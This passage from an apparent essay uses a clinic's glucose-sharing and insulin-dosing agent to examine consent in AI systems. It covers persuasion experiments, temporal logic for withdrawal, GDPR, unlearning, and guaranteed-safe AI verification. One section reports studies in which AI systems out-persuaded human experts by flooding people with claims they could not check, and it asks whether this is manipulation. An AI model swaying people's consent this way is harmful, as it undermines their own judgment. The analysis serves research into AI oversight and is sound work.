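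In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The best performers among the human persuaders could win £1,000.

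| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them and could see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement over their earlier results wasn't statistically significant.

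The fourth experiment is closer to consent because it measured what people did. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were tiny. The persuaders were also all strangers communicating by text, so Ana's own doctor might be more persuasive than these fundraisers.

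Speed and length seem to explain much of the AI systems' lead. The systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate.

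### Persuasion that uses only true statements

Suppose the clinic's agent sends Ana forty true statements in favour of sharing her readings, and she agrees. On Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts this isn't coercion. The agent doesn't propose to do anything to her if she refuses, so refusing is as good an option as before.

The answer is less clear in STIT logic. Lorini and Sartor informally explain influence as a change in someone's options or their payoffs, and the agent changes neither. But their formula refers only to which choices are rational at the next moment, so under the formula the agent has influenced Ana if the engineer marks refusing as rational before the messages and irrational after them. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) covers persuasion and deception as topics in their own right.

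The causal definition of deception depends on what Ana comes to believe, so true statements can still deceive her. If the forty statements describe the study's public funders in detail, she may conclude that no company is paying for it. The agent has then deceived her, provided it intended her decision and didn't share her belief. If all her beliefs are true, it hasn't deceived her.

Manipulation is the hardest to rule out. The agent may have an incentive and an intention to change Ana's mind, but so does an honest doctor who recommends a vaccine. Whether the agent is manipulating her depends largely on why a large number of claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little weight, more claims may raise the chance of reaching the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number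 of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, Ana is responding to reasons. In the third, forty irrelevant truths would have impressed her nearly as much, so it is much less clear that her yes reflects her own judgment.

An engineer can limit this risk without knowing which explanation is right. A program can check a cap on the length and speed of the agent's messages, because the cap refers only to the agent's own output. The cap would probably remove the agent's advantage over a human expert, but it would leave the agent about as persuasive as a champion debater. The clinic could also ban its agent from arguing for consent, so that it only answers Ana's questions.

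Persuasion also wears off before some consents expire. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Ana's consent expires on Friday, but a patient who agrees to share her readings for ten years may lose the attitude that led her to agree within the first year, while her consent record stays the same.

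## What happens when consent is withdrawn or circumstances change?

Ana's consent to share her readings was due to run until Friday, but she withdrew it on Wednesday at 20:00. The clinic's agent has to stop sending readings from then on. It is less obvious what should happen to the readings the research group already has, to a reading the agent sends before it receives notice of the withdrawal, or to a model the group has already trained on her data.

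### The "since" rule

The temporal rule for monitoring data use contained a condition that works for any consent. A consent holds if the person gave it and hasn't withdrawn it since:

$$\mathsf{Holds}(x,p):=\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}(x,p)\;\mathcal{S}\;\mathsf{Consent}(x,p)$$

A formula $\varphi\,\mathcal{S}\,\psi$ is true at a moment *u* if ψ was true at some moment *s*, no later than *u*, and φ has been true at every moment after *s*, up to and including *u*. A program doesn't have to search Ana's whole history to evaluate it. It can store one bit for each person and purpose and update it at every step:

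$$\mathsf{Holds}_u=\mathsf{Consent}_u\lor(\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}_u\land\mathsf{Holds}_{u-1})$$

The definition places no condition on φ at the moment *s*, so it has a bug if the log stores only dates. If a patient consents at 09:00 and withdraws at 20:00 on the same day, the formula still counts her as consenting the next morning. Replacing Consent with "Consent and not Withdraw" fixes this, although someone who withdraws and then changes her mind on the same day has to consent again the next day.

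Metric temporal logic can add an expiry date. The start of Friday is 87 hours after Monday at 09:00, so replacing $\mathcal{S}$ with $\mathcal{S}_{[0,87\,\text{h})}$ ends Ana's consent on time even if she does nothing.

Consents and withdrawals also have to match actions differently. A consent should cover the whole of an action, whereas a withdrawal should block the action if it touches any part of it:

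$$\textit{action}\sqsubseteq\textit{granted}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\textit{action}\sqcap\textit{withdrawn}\equiv\bot$$

Suppose Ana withdraws consent only for her overnight readings, and the agent is about to send a weekly average that includes the nights. Her consent covers the average because it is glucose data, but the average overlaps with the data she withdrew consent for. A program that tested withdrawal the same way as consent, by checking for full coverage, would look for a withdrawal covering the entire week, find none, and send the average.

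### Why a withdrawal defeats earlier conclusions

On Wednesday at noon, a program could reasonably infer that the clinic may send Ana's readings on Thursday. By 20:00 that conclusion is wrong, although the facts the program had at noon were all true. Ordinary logic can't represent this directly because it is *monotonic*, meaning that new facts never remove a conclusion. One solution is a default rule, like the presumption of capacity, under which consent continues unless the program receives notice of a withdrawal.

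Robol and colleagues instead keep the logic monotonic and record the time in each fact. An authorisation begins as an open interval, and a withdrawal closes the interval without deleting anything. It therefore remains true that Ana's consent covered Tuesday's transfer. The program's answers can still change from yes to no, because it answers no when it can prove that consent is absent and yes when it can't. A withdrawal can make that proof possible.

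A history that only grows creates a legal problem because, once processing ends, the GDPR lets a controller keep proof of consent only as long as it needs that proof for a legal duty or claim. An entry stating that Ana shared glucose readings with diabetes researchers reveals something about her health, so the clinic must eventually delete it. Robol and colleagues leave erasure outside their framework.

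### Retroactive and non-retroactive consent

In this framework, consent and withdrawal can each be non-retroactive, affecting only data collected from that moment on, or retroactive, affecting data collected earlier as well. Suppose Ana consents at time *g* and withdraws at *w*, while someone collects a reading at *c* and uses it at *u*. The four combinations of consent and withdrawal then permit different uses.

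| Consent | Withdrawal | Permitted uses | Still usable after Wednesday 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retroactive | Non-retroactive | $g\le c<w$ | Readings from Monday to Wednesday |
| Retroactive | Non-retroactive | $c<w$ and $u\ge g$ | All readings up to Wednesday |
| Non-retroactive | Retroactive | $c\ge g$ and $u<w$ | None |
| Retroactive | Retroactive | $g\le u<w$ | None |

The word "retroactive" is slightly misleading, since none of these forms changes the past. A retroactive consent on Monday lets researchers start using last year's readings, but it doesn't excuse any use they made of those readings in January. A later retroactive withdrawal doesn't turn Tuesday's lawful analysis into a breach.

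### Two errors in the withdrawal formulas

The formulas that Robol and colleagues give for withdrawal don't match this description. For a withdrawal at step 4, they state that the consent belongs to one of these classes, where ⊓ means "and" and ⊔ means "or":

$$\begin{aligned}
\textit{Non-retroactive}:\;&\neg\forall\textit{authorizes}.\big((\textit{Collection}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_4)\\
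&\qquad\sqcup(\textit{Access}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_4)\big)\\
\textit{Retroactive}:\;&\neg\forall\textit{authorizes}.\big((\textit{Collection}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_4)\\
&\qquad\sqcup(\textit{Access}\sqcap\exists\textit{accessedAt}.T_4\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_4)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The retroactive version is supposed to block later access to old data, but it covers only data collected at step 4 or later. Its extra condition, that the access also happens at step 4 or later, makes no difference because nobody can access data before they are collected. The two formulas are therefore equivalent.

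The negation is also in the wrong place. "Not everything the consent authorises is in this class" means only that the consent authorises at least one thing outside the class. It could still authorise everything inside the class too, so the formula doesn't stop anything. To close the interval, the negation has to come after the quantifier, and the retroactive version has to lose its condition on collection:

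$$\forall\textit{authorizes}.\,\neg\big((\textit{Collection}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_4)\sqcup(\textit{Access}\sqcap\exists\textit{accessedAt}.T_4)\big)$$

Both errors are also in the journal version of the paper. The paper's test scripts have different expected answers for the two kinds of withdrawal, so the software may well be correct even though the definition isn't.

### What must a controller do after a withdrawal?

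Under Robol and colleagues' generous interpretation of Article 7, the GDPR requires only the first row of the table. But Article 7(3) protects only processing done *before* the withdrawal. If the research group analyses Tuesday's reading on Thursday, the analysis comes after the withdrawal, even if the group collected the reading before it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reads the law the same way. In its summary of the rules on consent, it tells organisations that after a withdrawal "you must stop" (EDPB, 2026). Under the GDPR, even storing data counts as processing, so stopping normally means erasing the data, as Article 17 requires. Robol and colleagues come close to this reading elsewhere in their paper. They write that organisations must quickly halt processing and block further access, but then make an exception for non-retroactive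 withdrawal.

Arfelt and colleagues' logical version of the GDPR applies every withdrawal to old data as well as new. Robol and colleagues also criticise it for being less general, but on withdrawal it is closer to the law. They do see an advantage in retroactive withdrawal, because a company could keep the blocked data and restore them if the user returned. But the company should delete the data unless it has another ground for storing them.

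The clinic may keep its own copies of Ana's readings after she withdraws from the research, because it needs them to treat her and so has a legal ground other than her consent. Article 17 also lifts the duty to erase data if erasure would seriously impair scientific research. This exception covers only erasure, so the research group would still need a legal ground other than consent for any further analysis.

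An engineer might implement this with a condition such as "consent or another legal ground". After Ana withdraws consent, the program would continue by relying on the other ground. EU regulators don't accept switching grounds without notice like this, and expect a controller to choose its ground before it collects the data. The program should therefore store the chosen ground with each reading and check only that one.

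### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The disagreement about Article 7(3) comes down to one letter. If *w* is the moment when a person withdraws consent, the two readings of the article are

$$\begin{aligned}
\textit{Generous}:\;&\Box\,(\mathsf{Use}(c,u)\rightarrow c<w)\\
\textit{Strict}:\;&\Box\,(\mathsf{Use}(c,u)\rightarrow u<w)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the research group's program checks before every use that *c* is earlier than *w*. A verifier can easily prove that the program satisfies the generous formula. On Thursday at 10:00 the program analyses Ana's reading from Tuesday at 10:00. This passes the check because Tuesday comes before Wednesday, and a monitor that uses the same formula will report no violations however long it runs. If the group relies only on consent, each such analysis breaks the law.

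A lawyer could help find this mistake by saying whether the group may analyse Tuesday's reading on Thursday, so that her answer can be compared with the program's. She would probably miss it if she only read the formula.

The engineer can also avoid choosing between the two interpretations. Nobody can use a reading before someone collects it, so if $u<w$ then $c<w$, and any program that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the generous one. When one interpretation of a law implies the other, an engineer who proves that a program meets the stronger one has shown that it complies with both. The drawback is that the researchers lose data that a court might have let them keep.

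### Does consent last until someone ends it?

For Apeiron and colleagues, consent lasts until an act or event ends it, and a person who consented by an observable act can revoke her consent only by another observable act. If she could revoke it in her mind, she could accuse the other party of a violation it had no way of knowing about, or threaten to. So if Ana decides at 19:00 on Wednesday to stop sharing but doesn't tap the button until 20:00, her consent lasts until 20:00.

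On a rival view, Ana's consent also depends on her continuing capacity. The two ways to write this view give different results for the dose, for which Ana never withdrew consent.

| Rule | Thursday 03:00, confused | Thursday 08:00, well again |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}\;\mathcal{S}\;\mathsf{Consent}$ | Holds | Holds |
| $(\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}\;\mathcal{S}\;\mathsf{Consent})\land\mathsf{Capable}$ | Suspended | Holds |
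| $(\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}\land\mathsf{Capable})\;\mathcal{S}\;\mathsf{Consent}$ | Ended | Ended until she consents again |

If the capacity condition is outside the "since" operator, losing capacity suspends the consent. If it is inside, losing capacity ends it.

Surgery is a strong argument for the first rule. A patient under general anaesthetic has no capacity, and if losing capacity suspended her consent, no surgeon could rely on it to operate. Ana's pump would likewise have to stop adjusting her dose whenever she fell asleep. But the first rule doesn't suit every kind of action. In *R v JA* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that nobody can consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. One explanation is that an unconscious person can't change her mind, and for sex, unlike surgery, being able to do so matters more than anything she agreed to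 earlier. An engineer therefore needs to choose the rule for each kind of action.

In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, the expiry condition can be any statement about the world, so Ana and the clinic could agree that her consent ends if the clinic replaces its dosing software. Without such a condition, her consent would continue after the replacement. EU regulators are stricter about data and require new consent if the processing changes considerably.

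It seems reasonable to treat changes on the clinic's side differently from changes on Ana's. The clinic knows when it replaces its software or when the study gets a new sponsor, so it can easily ask Ana again. If Ana becomes pregnant or starts a new medicine, she may be the only one who knows, and a program can't end her consent based on a fact it doesn't have. Under the persistence rule, her consent continues after a change on her side unless she withdraws it.

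But Ana has to be free to withdraw. EU regulators require data controllers to let people withdraw without a charge or a worse service, but this doesn't stop Ana's insurer from raising her premium. If she had kept sharing her readings until Friday, nobody could have told from the log whether she was content to share them or couldn't afford to stop.

The monitoring algorithm of Apeiron and colleagues also handles some withdrawals badly, because it checks for broken norms before it checks for a withdrawal. Suppose Facebook scans a user's photo and she withdraws her consent before it suggests a tag. If Facebook then stops, it has scanned the photo without suggesting a tag, which breaks its commitment. The algorithm therefore marks the consent as violated and never reaches the line about withdrawal. Checking for a withdrawal first would fix this, as long as the program still recorded violations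 from before the withdrawal.

### Ana's week

With a few more invented events, Ana's week looks like this.

| Time | Event | Did her consent cover it? | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The agent sends a reading to the research group | Yes | After the withdrawal, the group stops using it and normally deletes it |
| Tuesday 22:00 | The agent raises her dose by 8% | Yes | Nothing changes, because she withdrew only the sharing |
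| Wednesday 12:00 | The group trains a model on her readings | Only if "research" included training | This depends on what the model retains |
| Wednesday 20:00 | Ana withdraws the sharing | | The clinic tells the agent and the group |
| Wednesday 20:05 | The agent, which hasn't heard yet, sends another reading | No | The clinic asks the group to delete it at once |
| Thursday 10:00 | The group analyses Tuesday's reading | No | The group stops the analysis |

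The "since" rule covers only the column about consent. The duties that follow a withdrawal need a formula about the future. For example, every recipient of Ana's data might have to delete them within a time Δ:

$$\Box\big(\mathsf{Withdraw}(x,p)\rightarrow\forall d,r\,(\blacklozenge\,\mathsf{Sent}(x,d,r,p)\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,\Delta]}\,\mathsf{Deleted}(d,r))\big)$$

Here ♦ means "at some time up to now" and ◇ means "at some time in the given period". If anyone has ever sent *x*'s data *d* to recipient *r* for purpose *p*, then *r* must delete *d* within the given period. The clinic can show from its log that it told the research group to delete the readings. But the information about whether the group did so, and whether it had passed copies to anyone else, is on somebody else's computers. At best the clinic receives a message confirming the deletion, which, like any record, may be wrong.

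### When the news arrives late

At 20:05 on Wednesday the agent sends a reading because it hasn't received Ana's withdrawal. If a withdrawal takes effect when she makes it, the agent has acted without consent, though perhaps nobody is to blame. If it takes effect only when the agent receives it, the agent has done nothing wrong.

The second rule is easier to program, since an agent can act only on information it has, but it would reward a clinic for having slow systems. Apeiron and colleagues argue for requiring an observable act so that neither party is unaware of a change. This argument has the same weakness, because a clinic could stay unaware by not checking its messages. A sensible compromise is to use the moment of withdrawal to decide what the clinic owes Ana, including deleting the extra reading, and to consider whether the delay was reasonable when deciding whom to blame.

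Robol and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the GDPR sets no time limit for processing a withdrawal, and that regulators usually allow a "reasonable" time. With their daily check, the clinic learned of Ana's withdrawal ten hours late. If her sensor takes a reading every five minutes, the agent sends 120 readings in those ten hours.

Programmers can limit this with a *lease*, a permission that runs out unless the agent keeps renewing it. The agent may act only if the clinic's server has confirmed within the last Δ minutes that Ana hasn't withdrawn:

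$$\Box\big(\mathsf{Send}(x)\rightarrow\mathsf{Holds}(x)\land\blacklozenge_{[0,\Delta]}\,\mathsf{Confirmed}(x)\big)$$

With a five-minute lease, at most about one reading gets through after the server receives her withdrawal. The lease doesn't help if her own phone is offline, so the app should show her that the withdrawal hasn't reached the server yet.

A lease works well for sharing Ana's readings because she isn't harmed if the agent stops sending them whenever the network fails. The same rule could be dangerous for the pump, because a broken connection would stop the agent from lowering her dose while her glucose was falling. For each action, the engineer has to decide what the agent should do when it doesn't know whether the consent still holds.

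### Actions that nobody can undo

Suppose Ana had also withdrawn her consent to the dose changes on Tuesday at 22:30, half an hour after the 8% increase. In the earlier example, an increase of that size lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL over a few hours. If a quarter of the effect has already happened, her glucose will fall by another 30 mg/dL whatever the agent does. She isn't wronged by an injection she had agreed to, but the clinic still has a duty of care and should warn her to eat something.

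The meaning of "stop" is also unclear. If the agent leaves the pump alone, the higher dose may continue. If it restores Monday's dose, it changes the dose again, which it no longer has consent to do. The "since" rule doesn't help, because it only switches permissions off. The clinic should have agreed with Ana on Monday what state the pump would return to if she withdrew. That agreement would be a separate consent, and her withdrawal would trigger it rather than end it.

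Surgery has the same structure. A patient who says "stop" before the first incision can leave, but if she says it halfway through, the surgeon may need to close the wound first. Respecting the withdrawal then means doing only what is necessary to stop safely. So a world model needs to mark the point in each action after which stopping immediately is unsafe, and the consent request should include that point.

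The clinic can move that point for the sharing. Suppose it keeps each reading for 24 hours before releasing it to the research group. Ana withdraws 59 hours after consenting, by which time her sensor has taken 708 readings. The last 288 are still at the clinic, which can cancel their release, so the group receives 420 readings instead of 708. A day's delay probably does the study very little harm. The same method works for many actions that AI agents take, such as sending an email or deleting a file, provided that the task isn't urgent.

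### Data already used to train a model

By the time Ana withdraws consent, the research group has trained a model on her readings. In Robol and colleagues' framework, the training counts as one access to her data, on Wednesday at noon. Like an agent that still has her reading in its context, the model can use what it learned without accessing her data again, so this use doesn't violate even the strict rule.

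Whether there is a violation depends on what the model retains. If someone can extract Ana's readings from it, the group is still storing her data. If the model has learned only how glucose usually behaves after breakfast, her withdrawal gives her a much weaker claim against its use. EU regulators have said since 2024 that models trained on personal data must be assessed case by case to determine whether they are anonymous.

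*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most reliable method is to delete the data and train again from the beginning, which can be extremely expensive for a large model. Faster methods aim for a model that nobody could tell apart from a retrained one. Let *M* be the model after unlearning and *R* a model retrained without Ana. One definition requires that, for every set *Z* of possible models,

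$$\Pr[M\in Z]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in Z]+\delta$$

and the same with *M* and *R* exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, any given outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If both are zero, the removal is exact.

An exact method that is cheaper than full retraining divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. With twenty equal groups, removing Ana means retraining one model, which takes about 5% of the work. The saving disappears when many people withdraw. If 60 patients withdraw before the next round of retraining and are spread randomly across the groups, the expected share of models that need retraining is

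$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{60}\approx95\%$$

The models may also be less accurate because each learns from less data.

By 2026 there were many approximate methods for removing data from large neural networks, including language models, but they generally came without a proof that the result was close to retraining without that data. Testing is a poor substitute for proof because a model can stop producing a fact and still contain it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material from language models by training them briefly on related text. A clinic that promises Ana it can remove her data from such a model therefore usually can't demonstrate that it has done so.

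It is easier to keep data out of a model than to remove it after training. The research group could wait before each training run, as with the 24-hour hold, and leave out everyone who has withdrawn by then. It should also ask for consent to training separately. Ana agreed to share her readings for less than four days, but a model may stay in use for years, so it could have outlasted her consent even if she had never withdrawn it.

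## Can a verifier prove that an AI system acts only with consent?

Engineers write rules about withdrawal, capacity and pressure, but Ana would probably say what she wants in one sentence: "Do nothing to me without my consent." Before a verifier can check the clinic's agent against that sentence, somebody has to translate it into a safety specification, which involves choices Ana never made.

### Translating Ana's request

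Let *r* be the clinic's agent and *a* be Ana. The most literal translation is

$$\Box\,\forall\alpha\;\big(\mathsf{Does}(r,\alpha)\rightarrow\mathsf{Consents}(a,r,\alpha)\big)$$

Under this rule the agent needs Ana's consent even to treat other patients, because the formula leaves out "to me". The engineer adds it:

$$\Box\,\forall\alpha\;\big(\mathsf{Does}(r,\alpha)\land\mathsf{Affects}(\alpha,a)\rightarrow\mathsf{Consents}(a,r,\alpha)\big)$$

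Now the agent can't ask for consent. A message to Ana affects her, and the agent has no consent to send it. The engineer can replace "affects Ana" with "would otherwise breach a claim of Ana's", which lets most messages through but requires the list of claims that an agent also needs for deciding whom to ask. After a few more choices she might arrive at

$$\Box\,\forall\alpha,p\;\big(\mathsf{Does}(r,\alpha,p)\land\mathsf{Claim}(a,r,\alpha)\rightarrow\mathsf{ValidNow}(a,r,\alpha,p)\lor\mathsf{Emergency}(a,\alpha)\big)$$

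*ValidNow* stands for valid consent that covers the present moment and that Ana hasn't withdrawn. Her sentence doesn't include the exception for emergencies.

| Ana's words | The choice | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do" | Whether leaving something alone counts | If your glucose is falling and the agent leaves the pump alone, has it broken the rule? |
| "nothing" | Whether trivial actions count | May the agent message you without asking first? |
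| "to me" | Only her body and data, or anything that affects her | Does the agent need your consent to move your doctor's other appointments? |
| "without" | Consent at the start, or throughout | If you change your mind halfway, must it stop at once? |
| "my" | Whether anyone can consent for her | If you are unconscious, may your husband decide? |
| "consent" | Any yes, or only a valid one | Does a yes count if you were too confused to follow the question? |
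| (no words) | Whether there are exceptions | May the agent cut your insulin without asking if you are in danger? |

If each choice has two answers, the sentence has 2⁷ = 128 translations, and seven questions are enough to pick one. But those questions cover only the choices that the engineer noticed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests one way to find others, which is to have an AI system search for cases where two candidate specifications give different verdicts, and then ask Ana about those cases. The paper is behind the most ambitious plan for proving things about AI systems.

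### Guaranteed-safe AI

The world model, safety specification and verifier introduced with Ana's case are the three parts of this plan. Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation never happens or a reliable upper bound on its probability. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that approaches a correct bound with more computing time. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where there is uncertainty, it should include too much rather than too little.

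They argue for proof because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. They argue for a world model because, without one, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs. It can prove that the agent sends the command "raise the dose by 8%" only under certain conditions, but not what the command does to Ana.

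Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Consent rules could belong to several of these levels.

| Level | Kind of specification | A consent rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | "Never act without consent", with a language model as judge |
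| 3 | A hand-written formal rule for a limited property | Every transfer of a reading has a consent record |
| 4 | A logical formula that uses neural networks for some human concepts | The formula with *ValidNow*, where a network decides whether Ana understood |

A proof at Level 4, which seems the natural level for expressing valid consent, concerns only the network's output. If Ana says yes while confused and the network classifies her consent as informed, the agent still satisfies the formula.

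A guarantee also weakens with time. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An agent that provably obeys its specification in the model then obeys it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Ana's consent runs for 87 hours, and an agent that acts on a new reading every five minutes takes 1,044 steps in that time. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for the whole period is only about 35%. A 99% guarantee requires an ε of about one in a hundred thousand.

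The plan has changed a lot since 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by David "davidad" Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he is now technical adviser and Nora Ammann is director.

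In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now builds open-source tools with which AI agents can write and prove software at scale, starting with cybersecurity. Security is easier to specify than consent, because an engineer can often state what a firewall must do without describing anyone's mind. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Getting these right was already the hard part of verifying consent.

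### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Davidad's own answer to the difficulty of specifying human values is to specify much less. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, as quoted in *Safety First* (2024), is that people can find a set of understandable features of how the world might develop, with two properties. Each feature is a score that is at most zero. If all the scores stay near zero, humanity very probably survives, and keeping them there is feasible with available technology. In symbols, for a possible course of events τ,

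$$f_1(\tau),\dots,f_k(\tau)\in(-\infty,0]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{all } f_i(\tau)\approx 0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{existential safety is very likely}$$

In his analogy to noise, a person can know that their hearing is safe below 80 decibels without understanding music. The ceiling at zero also matters, because a system gains nothing by pushing its score past "no violation". For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues require every safety specification to be bounded.

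The hypothesis concerns survival, so even if it is true, a system could satisfy every feature and still change Ana's dose without asking her. *Safety First* also reports that Davidad's optimism is about staying safe for a few weeks until someone finds a better solution, and that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

Davidad's favourite candidate for the features is that an AI system shouldn't cross people's *boundaries*, which brings the hypothesis close to consent. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says his goal is to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

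### What counts as crossing a boundary?

The usual mathematical tool is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Ana's senses, skin and movements could form such a blanket. If you know their state, learning more about the room tells you nothing further about her thoughts:

$$P(\textit{inside}\mid\textit{blanket},\textit{outside})=P(\textit{inside}\mid\textit{blanket})$$

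*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes to measure violations by how much information gets in past the blanket. In the discussion below that post, Davidad gives a more careful definition. Take two models of Ana. In the first, the outside world reaches her mind only through the normal channels, such as hearing. The second allows any causal shortcut. An action α crosses her boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, compared with the second, than it would have done without the action. Roughly,

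$$\big[\mathrm{Err}_1(\alpha)-\mathrm{Err}_2(\alpha)\big]-\big[\mathrm{Err}_1(\varnothing)-\mathrm{Err}_2(\varnothing)\big]>0$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the agent doesn't act. If a dull lecture sends Ana to sleep, the first model can explain it. If someone secretly injects her with a sedative, it can't.

Another participant had asked about particular cases, and Davidad's verdicts show how far a crossing is from an act that needs consent.

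| Act | Does it cross a boundary? | Would it normally need her consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | No |
| Sealing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | Yes |
| Destroying all her sources of food | Almost surely not | Yes, if they are hers |
| Withholding a cure from her | Definitely not | No, though it may be wrong |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement | Definitely not | The trade itself needs her agreement |
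| Showing her the advertisement first | Maybe | Not usually |

The middle column is Davidad's, and the last one applies the account of claims used for Ana. He would add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food, because of cases like the one about food.

A specification based on boundaries would protect Ana from changes to her pump that she hasn't consented to, but not from such sharing of her readings. Every change to the pump puts insulin into her body and so plausibly crosses her boundary, which gives the engineer part of the list of claims without surveying law or morality. Sending readings that the clinic already holds to a research group changes nothing inside her. *Agent membranes* mentions that it may also be useful to track information leaving a person, but these readings had already left Ana when her sensor sent them to the clinic.

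### Surgery and assault

A surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut. Both cross the boundary, and if the patient's body and the victim's body respond alike, nothing in the definition distinguishes the two cuts. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic doubts that any finite list of prohibitions could be enough for safety, and surgery is one of the counterexamples.

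Davidad raises the same case himself. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an overly strict system for protecting boundaries would stop the operation. He replies that the full theory should contain *boundary protocols*, an idea he takes from the researcher Andrew Critch, which would let people open their own boundaries. He considers this strictly better than his current version but admits that he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

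The shape of the missing piece is clear enough:

$$\mathsf{Violation}(r,a,\alpha)\iff\mathsf{Crosses}(\alpha,a)\land\neg\mathsf{ValidConsent}(a,r,\alpha)$$

The theory uses a consent condition to distinguish surgery from assault. To apply that condition, an engineer has to answer all the questions about information, capacity and freedom that boundaries were supposed to let them avoid.

Defenders can reply that the first systems don't need the second term. An engineer could forbid the AI system from crossing anyone's boundary, with or without consent, and leave surgery to human surgeons. This is coherent as long as the rule covers only the system's own actions. If the system's task is to prevent crossings by anyone, it has to stop the surgeons too. A system under this rule can't do much medicine, and Ana's agent couldn't run her pump. According to *Safety First*, Davidad accepts that his plan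 probably couldn't be used against cancer, because cancer takes place inside the blanket.

One could instead define a yes as valid if it comes from a mind whose boundary nobody has crossed. This definition handles some causes of confusion but misses others. If the agent raises Ana's insulin and the resulting low blood sugar confuses her, the agent has changed her thinking by a route other than her senses, so her next yes wouldn't count. But if she is confused because she skipped dinner, nobody has crossed her boundary, and her yes would count. Her insurer's letter wouldn't invalidate her yes either, since it reached her through ordinary reading. Davidad holds that exploiting someone's existing tendencies is not a violation, and he calls advertising a weak point of the whole concept.

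A sceptic in the same discussion suspects, without offering a proof, that every definition of a boundary will be too narrow or too wide. A narrow definition would leave easy ways to torture or destroy a person without crossing the boundary. Under a wide one, people would cross each other's boundaries all day, and the theory would have to rely on "implied consent" instead of the boundary. A commenter on Davidad's interview makes the related point that some boundaries depend on choices. Property lines vary with law and custom, and whether euthanasia is a violation can't be determined from a patient's metabolism.

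### From a record to valid consent

In 2022, Singh listed verification among the open problems of consent in AI. Legal and philosophical writing on consent mostly looks back at a violation, he notes, while an engineer needs to know beforehand whether an agent will respect a missing consent. There are two statements that she might try to prove about the clinic's agent:

$$\begin{aligned}
\textit{Recorded}:\;&\Box\,\forall x\;(\mathsf{Act}(x)\rightarrow\mathsf{Record}(x))\\
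\textit{Valid}:\;&\Box\,\forall x\;(\mathsf{Act}(x)\rightarrow\mathsf{Valid}(x))
\end{aligned}$$

Using existing methods, a verifier can prove *Recorded* from the code if the program has only one function that sends readings and that function looks for a matching record before it sends anything. To prove *Valid*, the verifier also needs the premise that every record reflects valid consent. That premise cannot be established from the code because it is about patients.

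Suppose that 95% of records reflect valid consent and that the agent acts 1,000 times, each time on a different record. It complies perfectly with *Recorded*, and the expected number of actions without valid consent is

$$1{,}000\times(1-0.95)=50$$

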